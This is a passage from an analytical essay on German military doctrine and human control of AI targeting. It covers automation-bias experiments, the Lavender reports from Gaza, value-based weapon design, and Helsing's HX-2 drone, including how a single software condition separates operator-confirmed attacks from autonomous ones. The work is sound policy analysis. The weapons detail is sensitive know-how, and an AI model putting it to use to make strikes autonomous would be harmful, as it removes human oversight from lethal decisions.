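Writing after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sauer thought it pointless to wait for a consensus in Geneva. He wanted Germany to regulate its own forces first and then campaign for rules abroad. He complained that Germany had no up-to-date, binding, official strategy for autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon had had a directive since 2012, and France had adopted a report by its defence ministry's ethics committee. The last three German coalition agreements contained only short passages rejecting weapons beyond human control. He thought the lack of a strategy made it harder for Germany to talk to worried citizens, work with allies and buy weapons jointly.

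He also argued that national rules would hardly restrict the Bundeswehr. It does not want autonomous weapons against people, and it could use all others against military targets as long as people kept effective control. This is a little too optimistic. Sauer says that infantry who use loitering munitions in a city must select and attack the targets themselves, for ethical and legal reasons. If Meinert followed a similar rule near the farms, he would have to ground his drone whenever the enemy jammed the link, and more rockets would hit the road. Sauer argues that soldiers need the rule for their own protection, because AI copes badly with unfamiliar situations and enemies can deceive it cheaply. His examples date from 2022 and AI has improved greatly since, but enemies will keep looking for new ways to deceive it.

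Germany has since done much of what he asked. The AI concept requires human control across the whole ministry and states what it involves. Table.Briefings' *AI guidelines* (2026) reported on 29 May that the results of the ministry's years of work on AI guidelines were available. Parliament's researchers also discuss the guidelines in their November paper.

The concept leaves two of Sauer's demands unmet. It does not rule out weapons that target only people unless those weapons also meet the other criteria for LAWS. Sauer also wanted the ministry to set out procedures for human control in each setting, from the frigate to the infantry platoon, but the concept only compares cities with air combat and the sea. Farmland with a few inhabited houses lies between these, and a battalion commander needs to know before jamming starts whether he may launch a drone there that nobody can call back.

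## Whether people still judge when machines recommend

Even if the ministry required a person to approve every attack near a farm, that person might do no more than press a button. Their approval would make the decision formally theirs, but to judge, they must also respond to the particular case. They would approve a strike on a launcher but reject the same recommendation if the vehicle were a farm trailer. Researchers can test this by giving people some wrong advice and watching what they do with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, and to act on the difference, "appropriate reliance". Judging requires at least this, and Innere Führung also asks that Sergeant Yilmaz be able to argue for holding back a lawful strike.

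### How judgment can fail

At least six things can leave Yilmaz with the power to decide and little else:

- *Automation bias*, or trusting the machine too readily, leads her to approve a "launcher" that is visibly a trailer, or to overlook a real launcher because the software did not mark it.
- *Too little time* means that she has to answer before she can finish the checks that the case needs.
- *Too many cases* means that she could examine any one of them properly, but not all of them, so each gets less attention.
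- *Opaque reasons* leave her with a result and no way of knowing what in the picture produced it.
- *Loss of skill*, or deskilling, sets in when she has checked marked pictures for so long that she can no longer find a launcher in unmarked video.
- *Pressure to agree* arises when a rejection costs her an explanation, or the blame if the launcher fires, while an approval costs her nothing.

The BMVg acknowledges much of this in an annex to its 2026 AI concept. The user-side risks it lists include excessive trust, deskilling, a loss of freedom to decide, and diffusion of responsibility, in which people behave as if the decision were no longer theirs.

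People can also err in the opposite direction, by rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than their own opinion. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. A reviewer who rejects every recommendation is not exercising judgment either.

### What the experiments found

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked participants to imagine directing armed drones and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of twelve rounds, eight pictures flashed past, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

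The robot's answers were random. When its answer differed from theirs, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second experiment, with 423 people, they reversed it 67 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. These effects are very large, but the participants were not soldiers, and the task made them doubt their memory and gave them nothing to check it against.

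Future officers did much better on a task they could check. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed everything they needed, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

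Training may explain the gap, but Kahn and colleagues admit that the experiment cannot prove it. West Point selects its cadets, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. The cadets were no better than the civilians at using good advice. In both groups, participants did not follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, although this figure includes trials in which they simply felt sure of their first answer.

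The civilians came from an older and larger study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those who knew a little trusted it too much. This excess trust levelled off among those who knew most.

Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, highlights a study of people who might use such a system. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants showed strong aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, especially when a strike threatened to cause high collateral damage. This is the best evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the screen shows. However, an experiment cannot easily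 reproduce the months of shifts in a real war during which habits form.

Experience with a reliable machine can make its next mistake harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The first ten suggestions they saw were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of X-rays that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Among very experienced radiologists it fell less, from 82 to 46 per cent.

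Tiredness adds to the problem. In a simulated search for undersea threats, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that automatic cues did not help participants detect more threats when they were alert. As participants tired, they became more confident in their false alarms.

Some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. For *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at Britain's defence laboratory, asked 295 people whether faces were real or synthetic. Those who received AI advice followed it in 30.5 of 40 cases when it was right and in 17.9 of 40 when it was wrong. Advice that supposedly came from humans had almost the same effect. A confident captain might therefore mislead Yilmaz as easily as a confident program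 could.

None of these experiments involved German soldiers. The Bundeswehr cannot assume that teaching people about conscience makes them better at spotting a mislabelled trailer.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and became more dangerous because established practice favoured the automated settings.

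The crews were therefore not solely to blame for automation bias. Their organisation had made trusting the machine the normal way to work, and anyone with doubts had to depart from normal practice. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that senior people are at fault if they write standing procedures telling soldiers to trust an AI system more than it deserves.

### Twenty seconds per target

The most disputed recent case is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that it had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. One source described human staff as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man (Longreads, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), the list reportedly held up to 37,000 names at one point, and intelligence staff knew the system was only 90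 per cent accurate. All the sources were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

The Israeli military rejects this account. Its spokesman told UPI (2024) that the database supports human analysis without replacing it. He said analysts must examine each target independently, and an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports a similar defence by two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who argue that Lavender is used at a very early stage and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then review its proposals. But The Conversation quotes an intelligence officer who said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

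Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders had decided to require under their rules of engagement. If that is correct, it suggests that commanders had made the important decision earlier, when they chose that threshold, and the analysts may still have exercised little judgment.

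The military's directives and the anonymous accounts can also both be true, because staff under pressure may not do what a directive requires. If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 contained about 3,700 people who did not belong on it, and checking only that a target was male would not have removed any of the men among them. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours. At ten minutes per name, it would take about 6,200 hours, or about a month for 25 analysts working eight hours a day. If the checks were as hasty as reported, that was at least partly a staffing decision.

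Members of the German parliament from Die Linke, a left-wing opposition party, asked the government about Lavender and about such systems in general, citing the 20 seconds and automation bias in the introduction to their questions. On 20 January, the government replied in *Einsatz von KI-gestützten Zielsystemen im militärischen Kontext und völkerrechtliche Implikationen* (Bundesregierung, 2026, printed paper 21/3726) that it knew Israel used AI alongside manual analysis to record and pre-screen possible targets, but had no further details.

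The members also asked what minimum requirements a lawful targeting system must meet, and whether an algorithm may classify someone as a militant without human verification. The Bundesregierung answered these together with other questions, saying that international law applies, that preserving human control is of central importance and that states must review new weapons. It also referred the members to a statement it had made to the United Nations. Its reply did not cover what a German reviewer must see and do before approving a target. The government could have explained this while still reasonably declining to assess an ally's system from press reports.

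### A thousand recommendations

The number of wrong recommendations that get approved can depend heavily on the reviewer. Suppose the software at Yilmaz's brigade recommends 1,000 targets over several weeks, and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. Yilmaz catches half of the errors if she has six minutes for each recommendation, but only a tenth if she has ninety seconds. In both cases she approves all 900 correct recommendations.

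| | Nobody checks | Ninety seconds each | Six minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong strikes approved | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Strikes approved in total | 1,000 | 990 | 950 |
| Share of approved strikes that are wrong | 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| Hours of work | 0 | 25 | 100 |

A person approves every strike in both of the last two columns, but the hurried review hardly improves on no review. The slower one takes 75 more hours and prevents 40 more wrong strikes, or less than two hours of a sergeant's time for each wrong strike prevented. But if Yilmaz also rejected 5 per cent of the correct recommendations during the slower review, 45 real targets would survive.

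An inspector could not tell from the reviewer's approval rate how well she was doing. She approves 99 per cent of recommendations when hurried and 95 per cent when not, but a careful reviewer of excellent software might also approve 99 per cent. The inspector would need to know how many of the software's errors she caught.

Now suppose better software is wrong only 2 per cent of the time. If the brigade still receives 1,000 recommendations, Yilmaz lets only 18 errors through even when she hurries, far fewer than she did when she carefully reviewed the old software's recommendations. But if the brigade uses the new software to produce 10,000 recommendations, she lets 180 through. Better software protects families near the targets only if commanders do not offset the improvement by striking more often.

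### Which remedies help?

Some evidence supports training, mainly from West Point. The BMVg requires staff to be able to check whether an AI system's output is plausible and to recognise faulty suggestions. It wants a short basic course for everyone and a fuller one for people who regularly use AI results in decisions. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that the short course carries a risk, because people who know a little about AI may trust it more than people who know nothing. A useful exercise for Yilmaz would include planted errors, and she would learn afterwards how many she had missed.

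Forced delay gives people time to form an opinion before they see the machine's. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that people over-rely on AI less when they decide before seeing its answer. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest a period of deliberation before the advice appears. But the participants in their own experiments had already committed to an answer, and most still gave it up when the robot disagreed. A delay helps Yilmaz if she can use it to open the full video, but it does little for Corporal Behrens, whose target may drive away in twenty seconds.

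In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced the soldiers' aversion to the algorithm, which helps when the algorithm is right. The finding does not show that soldiers got better at noticing when it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation such as "long vehicle, raised tube" is useful to Yilmaz because she can look for the tube herself.

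Showing uncertainty helps only if people respond to it and the figures reflect how likely the machine is to be right. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they heard that testing was still going on. The two descriptions made little difference to the civilians. The cadets' response was sensible, but the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the better-tested adviser was no more likely to be right about the aircraft in front of them. A label on a real system could mislead soldiers in the same way if the makers had tested the system in a desert and the brigade was using it among Lithuanian farms.

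The BMVg also requires practice without AI, though only in critical areas. It warns that staff who use AI constantly or incorrectly can lose abilities they will need when the AI fails, for example because an enemy has disrupted it. The ministry wants units to develop and train alternative procedures for such failures. For staff work, it wants people to use language models mainly to check quality and to reflect, and it requires the steps of a person's own reasoning to remain visible.

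The rule is sound, but it doesn't specify how often people must practise or how well they must do. Practice also needs someone who knows the right answers. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. If the software has taught Yilmaz to take every long trailer for a launcher, switching it off for a day will not correct her.

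None of these remedies removes the pressure to agree. The BMVg forbids AI systems to influence decisions through manipulative displays or suggestive wording, and wants leaders to learn how to insist on not using AI. Both rules are useful, but Yilmaz's willingness to disagree will also depend on what happens to the first colleague who rejects a whole page of targets.

### How good is judgment without the machine?

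Supporters of decision support can fairly point out that people also make serious mistakes when they rely on their own judgment. Colonel Klein had no AI at Kunduz when he concluded that there were no civilians on the sandbank. In Holbrook's deliberately difficult task, people misidentified 28 and 35 per cent of the targets before they received the robot's assessment. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

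The BMVg notes that people are sometimes slower and more prone to error than AI systems, so it wants its risk management to count the risks of doing without AI as well as those of using it. Software could also leave people more room for judgment. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the ideal case, in which people hand technical details to a system and spend more time on larger questions such as compliance with humanitarian law.

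If Yilmaz's brigade would get 20 per cent of its targets wrong without software, even her hurried review, with 9.1 per cent wrong, would more than halve the share of wrong strikes. That matters to anyone who cares about the family at the farm, and appealing to human judgment is a poor answer if more civilians die as a result.

But nearly all of that improvement comes from the software, since Yilmaz catches only ten of its hundred errors. The six-minute review would bring the share down to 5.3 per cent, so the brigade can have both good software and a person who judges. If its commander decides that there is no time for the slower review during the war, he should not count Yilmaz's approval as a safeguard. He would be close to using the software with nobody checking it, and he should ask whether he would accept that.

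## Designing weapon systems to fit Innere Führung

Engineers decide years in advance what a reviewer like Sergeant Yilmaz will see on her screen, and this partly determines what she can notice when she is hurried. Some German researchers therefore propose that developers treat the values of Innere Führung as requirements for a machine, like range or weight, and test whether the finished product meets them.

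Yvonne Hofstetter, co-founder and joint managing director of the company 21strategies, has worked out this proposal in detail. *Wie KI Innere Führung lernt* (Hofstetter, 2022) sets out a method, and *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023) presents it in English. Both studies come from the Defense AI Observatory, a research group at the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg. The observatory is part of GhostPlay, a project that develops AI for fast military decisions with funding from a Bundeswehr research centre. Hofstetter has a professional stake in the method because she is responsible for applying it in GhostPlay.

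### What ten officers wanted

The studies draw on interviews with ten Bundeswehr officers in 2022. The sample was not representative, and the guiding question was leading. The officers were asked to help create a "morally good Smart Comrade" that the Bundeswehr would willingly use and that would establish technological leadership. All ten supported using AI.

In interviews of this kind, answers often converge on the same terms after ten or twelve people, but Hofstetter found that the officers' answers did not. They associated Innere Führung with dozens of things, from love of adventure to restraint. One general expected others to object that "ethical" just means winning.

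The officers agreed that the military leader who uses an AI system is responsible for it. In return, they wanted thorough and realistic training, standards for how often the system may be wrong, and the freedom to decide whether to use it.

### From values to requirements

Hofstetter thinks engineers cannot build anything from such a mixture until someone sorts it. To do this, she uses IEEE 7000-2021, a standard published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in September 2021. The vote on whether it should apply to defence systems was very close. Two other international standards bodies adopted it in 2022. Certification under the standard covers single systems, not whole companies.

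Hofstetter and Verbovszky explain the method with a hypothetical "Smart Gepard", a retired three-person anti-aircraft tank converted into an uncrewed robot using AI.

1. *Describe the system and its use.* The team decides whether the system includes only the software or also the sensors and the network that supplies its data. It also specifies whether the Gepard is a demonstrator or will fight in Ukraine.
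2. *Identify who is affected.* A demonstrator may interest only auditors, parliament, procurement officials and researchers. A weapon in combat also affects soldiers, civilians and opposing governments.
3. *Elicit values.* A "value lead", who must hold back personal opinions, asks these people about the system in three ways: what good and harm it would do, which general moral rules apply to it, and how it would change its users' character, for example by making them careless.
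4. *Group and rank the values.* The value lead assigns each statement to a core value, such as human dignity. The people consulted approve the resulting tables, and the team then ranks the groups. The ranking must also consider present and future law, as well as the manufacturer's mission and legitimate economic interests.
5. *Derive value requirements.* The team states what each value demands in a form that someone can test. A requirement may concern training or organisation as well as technology.
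6. *Derive system requirements.* The team asks what could defeat each value requirement and adds safeguards, giving more weight to those against greater risks. If a core value itself is in danger, the team may not simply rank the risk, and developers must take precautions as early as possible.

### From dignity to a button

In the studies' main example, someone says that the Smart Gepard must not act on its calculations without authorisation. The value lead assigns this statement to human dignity and calls it "human authorization of fire". An operator needs information to authorise fire, so the screen might show the probability that the target is a legitimate adversary (98.9 per cent in the example), a countdown of the seconds left in which firing would be useful, and a button that hands the target over to the AI. Developers might then have to show that the countdown is also correct on data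 they did not use to build it.

Each step is reasonable, but the resulting screen would not help Corporal Behrens much. It would show him how confident the software is and how quickly he has to act, but not the washing in the farmyard. The countdown measures how long a shot would still work, regardless of how long a person needs to judge it, and might hurry him.

The percentage is also misleading because "legitimate adversary" is a legal conclusion. In the collection by Färber and colleagues, Tassilo Singer, who works on military AI at the consultancy Capgemini, thought in 2022 that software could distinguish a tank from a car but would have difficulty where an object's status depends on how someone is using it. AI has become much better at understanding context since then, but Behrens still cannot tell from a single figure whether the uncertainty is about the vehicle or the law. A display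 reading "Launcher, 98.9 per cent; people nearby, not checked" would be more useful.

The officers' remarks about responsibility suggest a better design. One said that a leader should be able to explain afterwards why he acted. Another worried that if soldiers died because of an AI's decision, their relatives would have nobody to talk to about it. The table compares the studies' example with a version for Behrens's drone based on responsibility.

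| Step | Dignity, in the studies | Responsibility, for Behrens |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The AI must not fire without authorisation | I must be able to explain why I fired |
| What the value involves | A human authorises fire | The operator knows the reasons for and against the strike |
| Value requirement | The operator sees a probability and a countdown | The operator sees the surroundings and what the software has not checked |
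| System requirement | The countdown allows for uncertain sensor data | The drone sends a wide picture, and a "hold" button alerts Meinert |
| Test | Is the countdown right on unfamiliar data? | How many planted signs of a family do operators notice in twenty seconds? |

The test in the last column covers the operator as well as the software. If most operators miss the washing, the design fails the test even if the software works perfectly. The Bundeswehr would then have to give operators more time or keep the drone away from farms.

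### FCAS and its ethics forum

The most prominent project to try such ideas was the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which began in 2017 and was meant to give Germany, France and Spain a new fighter with uncrewed escorts and a combat cloud. In the collection by Färber and colleagues, Wolfgang Koch writes that FCAS was the first major German military project to work on turning ethical and legal principles into technology from the start. A working group on responsible technology, whose website was the FCAS Forum, took on this task.

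Koch starts from the principle that designers must build a machine so that someone can answer for using it. In 2022 he reported that an "Ethical AI Demonstrator" was in development. The air force had helped with its scenarios, in which people would work with military AI under realistic stress and learn its limits. The demonstrator was also meant to clarify technical questions, such as how to confine learning algorithms within more predictable ones and how to make a system degrade gradually instead of failing suddenly.

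Another Fraunhofer institute tried a simpler approach outside FCAS. Fraunhofer IOSB's *Whitepaper zur ethischen Verantwortung beim Einsatz von KI in der militärischen Aufklärung* (2025) announced a study with the sensor maker Hensoldt. The two partners applied four principles (fairness, traceability, transparency and responsibility) to classifying ships, guarding a military camp and reconnaissance in a city, and concluded that responsible use is possible. Hofstetter thinks such ready-made lists of principles are too narrow, partly because they include qualities like transparency that any good software should have.

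Germany and France gave up their joint fighter on 8 June 2026 (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault had been unable to agree, according to Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*. Shephard's *FCAS future fighter jet collapse* reports that the fighter part of the programme has ended. The existing contracts end this year (Sprenger, 2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*). It is unclear what has become of the demonstrator and the forum, but the aircraft they were meant to influence has been abandoned.

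The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, wants to choose an alternative by the end of March 2027, as dpa-AFX reported in *Pistorius* (2026). Germany could join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) of Britain, Italy and Japan, whose aircraft is due in service in 2035, or Airbus could develop another aircraft with European partners for the early 2040s. Linnemann (2026), in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, describes a report, denied by the Italian government, that Italy would accept Germany only as an observer. As an observer, Germany would have no part in the design, so it could not add any value requirements. Even as a full member, it would have to agree on them with three countries that do not share Innere Führung. A new project would suit Hofstetter's method better, because the method begins before anyone has decided what the machine is for.

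### Three different aims

People who want to build Innere Führung into weapons can mean at least three things.

They may want *software that obeys legal limits*, such as a drone that never attacks inside an area Meinert has marked as protected. Singer thinks part of the law can be treated this way. The duty to distinguish military targets from civilians requires an armed force to recognise them, classify them and treat them differently, but a human need not do the sorting. He excludes rules that call for weighing values against each other. He also proposes comparing decisions made with AI to purely human ones in simulations, including borderline cases and clear violations. Such software can save lives, but it does not improve Behrens's judgment, and an army without Innere Führung would need it just as much.

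They may want *software that helps a person judge*, such as a wide picture of the farm. Such software clearly serves the doctrine as written, because the BMVg's regulation is addressed to soldiers, who are meant to act from insight and conscience. One of Hofstetter's officers hoped that AI could spare people mistakes that would burden their conscience for life.

Helping people judge is easily confused with making them comfortable. Hofstetter and Verbovszky attribute unease about autonomous weapons to people's dislike of waiting for the effects of their decisions. In their account, a soldier who deploys AI needs willpower to hold off doubts until it acts. They count such misgivings among the "un-values" that a value analysis should include. But a misgiving may be the beginning of a decision of conscience, as it was for Major Pfaff. A display that calms Behrens without showing him anything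 about the farm would make him more willing to use the weapon and less likely to notice that he shouldn't.

Finally, some people speak of *software that holds values itself*. The studies' titles suggest this, and one officer described the result as a kind of Innere Führung for AI. Hofstetter and Verbovszky argue against it because, like Koch, they regard AI as an object that cannot bear responsibility. They add that law is for people, who are free to break it, whereas a rule enforced by a machine is coercion, like a car that will not start until everyone has buckled up. If they are right, AI cannot learn Innere Führung in the doctrine's sense. Elsewhere they are less careful and predict that the AI will be the commander.

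### Do values survive the process?

A critic can object that values lose their content when they become checklists. The officers named mercy as part of human dignity, but the example ends with a percentage, a countdown and a button. Hofstetter writes that the method makes an AI's ethics measurable. Testers can measure whether the countdown is accurate, but even an accurate countdown can rush someone into a bad decision.

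Hofstetter replies that the method was designed to avoid checklists. Each system gets its own analysis, and the tables in that analysis let anyone trace a feature back to the person whose concern led to it. Requirements can also be organisational, so mercy might become a rule that an operator may hold fire without giving a reason. This is a good answer, but it depends on precise language, which the two studies do not always use. The German study applies the standard's term "value demonstrator" to authorising fire as an aspect of dignity, while the English one uses it for the technical or organisational means of achieving such things.

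A deeper problem is that one core value can support opposite designs. The studies treat both crew protection and human authorisation of fire as parts of dignity. Protecting the crew is a reason to take them out of the Gepard, but if the enemy then jams the link, nobody can authorise fire. The team must use the ranking to decide whether the tank should then stop shooting or continue without authorisation, because dignity alone does not settle the question.

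### Who makes the moral choices?

This leads to the objection that engineers make moral choices no soldier sees. In Hofstetter's method, the value lead, the manufacturer and the people they invite make these choices together. The method counts civilians among those affected, but the family at the farm cannot attend a workshop as soldiers can. The manufacturer's economic interests do count in the ranking, and a company that wants to sell uncrewed tanks has a reason to rank crew protection highly.

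Hofstetter and Verbovszky mention the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft as examples of fatally poor software design. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down on the basis of a single faulty sensor, and had left it out of the pilots' manuals. Behrens would be in a similar position to those pilots if designers had cropped his picture to save bandwidth and nobody had told him. Yet one of the officers thought only the user could be held responsible, not the developer who wrote the program five years earlier.

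Defenders can reply that engineers make such choices in every weapon anyway, usually without calling them moral. Under this method, the choices are at least written down and submitted for approval. Koch also demands that analyses of responsibility in major digital arms projects be as public and open to checking as possible. I think the defenders' reply succeeds if the tables reach the people who use the weapon. Behrens should learn in training what the designers left off his screen and why, even if the rest of the analysis is secret.

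### Does the method change what people do?

The two studies draw on ten interviews and a fictional tank, and neither tests whether a weapon designed this way leads to better decisions. A certificate would show that a manufacturer had followed the process and met its requirements, but operators might still approve the same wrong strikes as before.

A defender could fairly argue for trying the method because the standard was only a year old when the first study appeared, and engineers often adopt safety procedures before anyone can prove they work. Researchers could also test it now by designing two screens for the same drone, one with the method and one without, and giving soldiers some wrong recommendations on each, as in the experiments on automation bias. They should also check whether the soldiers can explain their decisions afterwards. If the screens produce the same results, the method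 may still be useful for recording who decided what, but the Bundeswehr should not pay for it as a way to improve judgment.

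## What Helsing and other German firms say about human control

The Bundeswehr has begun buying attack drones from Helsing, Stark Defence and Rheinmetall, so these companies' designs now determine much of what an operator like Corporal Behrens will see and be able to stop. Helsing, a Munich software and drone company founded in 2021, has described human control in the most detail.

### What the firms promise

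When Helsing (2024) unveiled its HX-2 loitering munition on 2 December 2024, co-founder Gundbert Scherf promised autonomy with "full human control and oversight". New Atlas reports a narrower assurance from the company, that a person always stays in control of "critical decisions". Helsing's sales chief, Simon Brünjes, presented the drone to journalists in July 2025. According to Calibre Defence's report on that event, *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, Helsing could technically let the AI decide to attack, but leaves the decision to people for ethical reasons and because Western armed forces demand it. Barone (2026), in *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac*, reports that company representatives at a trade fair again stressed human control and the need to train operators in the limits of AI.

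The most thoughtful statement is on Helsing's undated ethics page, *Dedication To Mission*. Helsing writes that how well a person scrutinises an AI depends on mental load, tiredness, screen design and how reliable the AI seems. This agrees with the experiments on automation bias and goes further than most official promises that "a human decides".

The other firms say less about human control. Stark (2026) gave details of range, endurance and accuracy when it announced its Bundeswehr contract, and remarked on European deterrence, but did not mention human control. According to Janes (2026), Rheinmetall says its FV-014 can stay in the air for 70 minutes and monitor targets until it engages them, but this description does not make clear who orders the attack. Quantum Systems, Airbus's partner in the competition for Uranos KI, is best known for reconnaissance drones, where the main concern is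 what information the software leaves out.

None of these statements refers to Innere Führung. Hofstetter's company, 21strategies, does refer to it in its work for GhostPlay, but Helsing appeals to democracy and open societies in general, which is understandable for a firm with customers in several countries. A democracy can decide through its parliament to buy a weapon and then order its operators to approve every target, but under Innere Führung it also matters whether Behrens understood what he approved and could have refused. Helsing's remark about tired operators is closer to the doctrine than its remarks about democracy are.

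### What each machine does

| Product | What the machine does | What the person does | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| HX-2, a loitering munition | Flies to the reported place, finds the target and dives | Orders the launch and confirms the target | Finishes an approved attack; accounts differ on whether it may start one |
| Altra, software for reconnaissance and strikes | Merges live data and suggests which weapon should take which target | Directs the attack, often with several drones | Drones continue with the software on board |
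| Centaur, an AI pilot | Flies a fighter and tells the pilot when to fire | Switches it on and can take back control | The pilot is on board and needs no link |
| CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed jet | Flies missions alone or in a swarm, with Centaur as pilot | Plans, controls and watches from elsewhere | Not explained at the unveiling |

UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* reports how Niklas Köhler, another co-founder, described an HX-2 attack to journalists. Any reconnaissance vehicle can supply the target. The HX-2 receives coordinates and a description, such as a battle tank in position. After the operator orders the launch, the drone flies to the area and searches for the tank on its own. The operator confirms that it has found the right one, and the drone then attacks on its own. Helsing calls this having an operator "on the loop", which usually means that a person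 watches and can step in. The sequence Köhler described is stricter than that, because the drone waits for confirmation before it attacks.

Calibre Defence reports that the drone can still track and hit its target if the link fails after that confirmation. Behrens has judged this launcher at this farm, but without the link he can't call off the dive if a child runs into the yard.

It is less clear what happens if the link fails earlier. According to Meta-Defense (2025), Helsing's public documentation describes a drone that searches for its target, re-identifies it and strikes, while an operator stays in or on the loop for critical decisions. Janes takes the company's information to mean that a drone without a link could still search for, identify and engage targets. The difference matters because a drone that can identify targets, rather than only re-identify the launcher that someone chose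 before take-off, might choose another.

Even on the first reading, nobody can confirm a decision once the link is broken, so the launch would have to be the last critical decision. The HX-2 has a range of 100 kilometres and a top speed of 220 kilometres per hour, so a full-range flight takes at least 27 minutes. In that time, the family could come home, or a farm lorry could park where the launcher had been.

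Helsing's *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform* describes software that suggests weapons for targets and lets operators direct swarms of drones. One person can use it to control several HX-2s. In September 2025 Helsing joined the Danish company Systematic to develop such software further, and Rozouvan (2025), in *DSEI 2025*, quotes the aim as "less operators and more drones". This aim is hard to reconcile with the company's ethics page. Helsing lists mental load among the things that weaken a person's scrutiny, and if Behrens has twenty seconds per request with six drones, he has ten with twelve. The company could fairly answer that steering a drone by hand leaves a pilot little attention for the farmyard and that its software frees him to look, but this is true only for one drone, or perhaps three.

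Helsing (2025) reports that Centaur controlled a Swedish Gripen E over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June, in a simulated fight against another Gripen beyond visual range. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and gave fire commands to the pilot, and a safety pilot could take back control at any time. Despite the name, this looks a little like a minotaur, because the machine steers and signals to a human when to shoot. A German pilot would be free to ignore the command, but he would have to judge it at the speed of air combat and from a position the machine had chosen.

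Unlike the Gripen, the CA-1 Europa has no safety pilot. Helsing presented the three-to-five-ton aircraft as a design study in September 2025 and wants it in service by 2029, according to Breaking Defense's *Germany’s Helsing unveils AI enabled CA-1 Europa UCAV* (2025). Janes adds that the company will supply a system for operators to plan, control and monitor missions. The Gripen's pilot could take back control using the controls in front of him, but a CA-1 operator would have to send a signal that an enemy will try to block. Neither report explains who would approve an attack.

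Helsing also makes weapons for which it would be unwise to promise that a person will approve every shot. In October 2026 it presented CONTRA, an AI-based air defence system with two kinds of interceptor for fast attack drones and cruise missiles. hartpunkt's *CONTRA, AD-1 Inferno und AD-2 Ambush* (2026) describes the system as autonomous. People would control it mainly through testing and limits on where it fires, as with a frigate's guns.

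### A change of settings

The HX-2 already has nearly everything it would need to attack alone. It navigates by comparing the ground below with a stored map, its software can recognise and classify objects, and it can finish a dive without a link to the operator. A person remains part of the attack because the drone waits for confirmation. In software, that wait can be a single condition, "attack only if the operator has confirmed". If a programmer replaces it with "attack if the match is above 95 per cent", the drone becomes an autonomous weapon that can attack without anyone having looked at the target and its surroundings.

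Russia has reportedly made such a change to its Lancet by software update, and Helsing regards the HX-2 as Europe's answer to the Lancet. A careful army making this change would also test the recognition software much harder, because nobody would be there to catch its mistakes, and would repeat the legal review. An army that is losing a battle under heavy jamming may be less careful. The restriction on the HX-2 is therefore a decision that its makers and users can reverse, not a technical limit.

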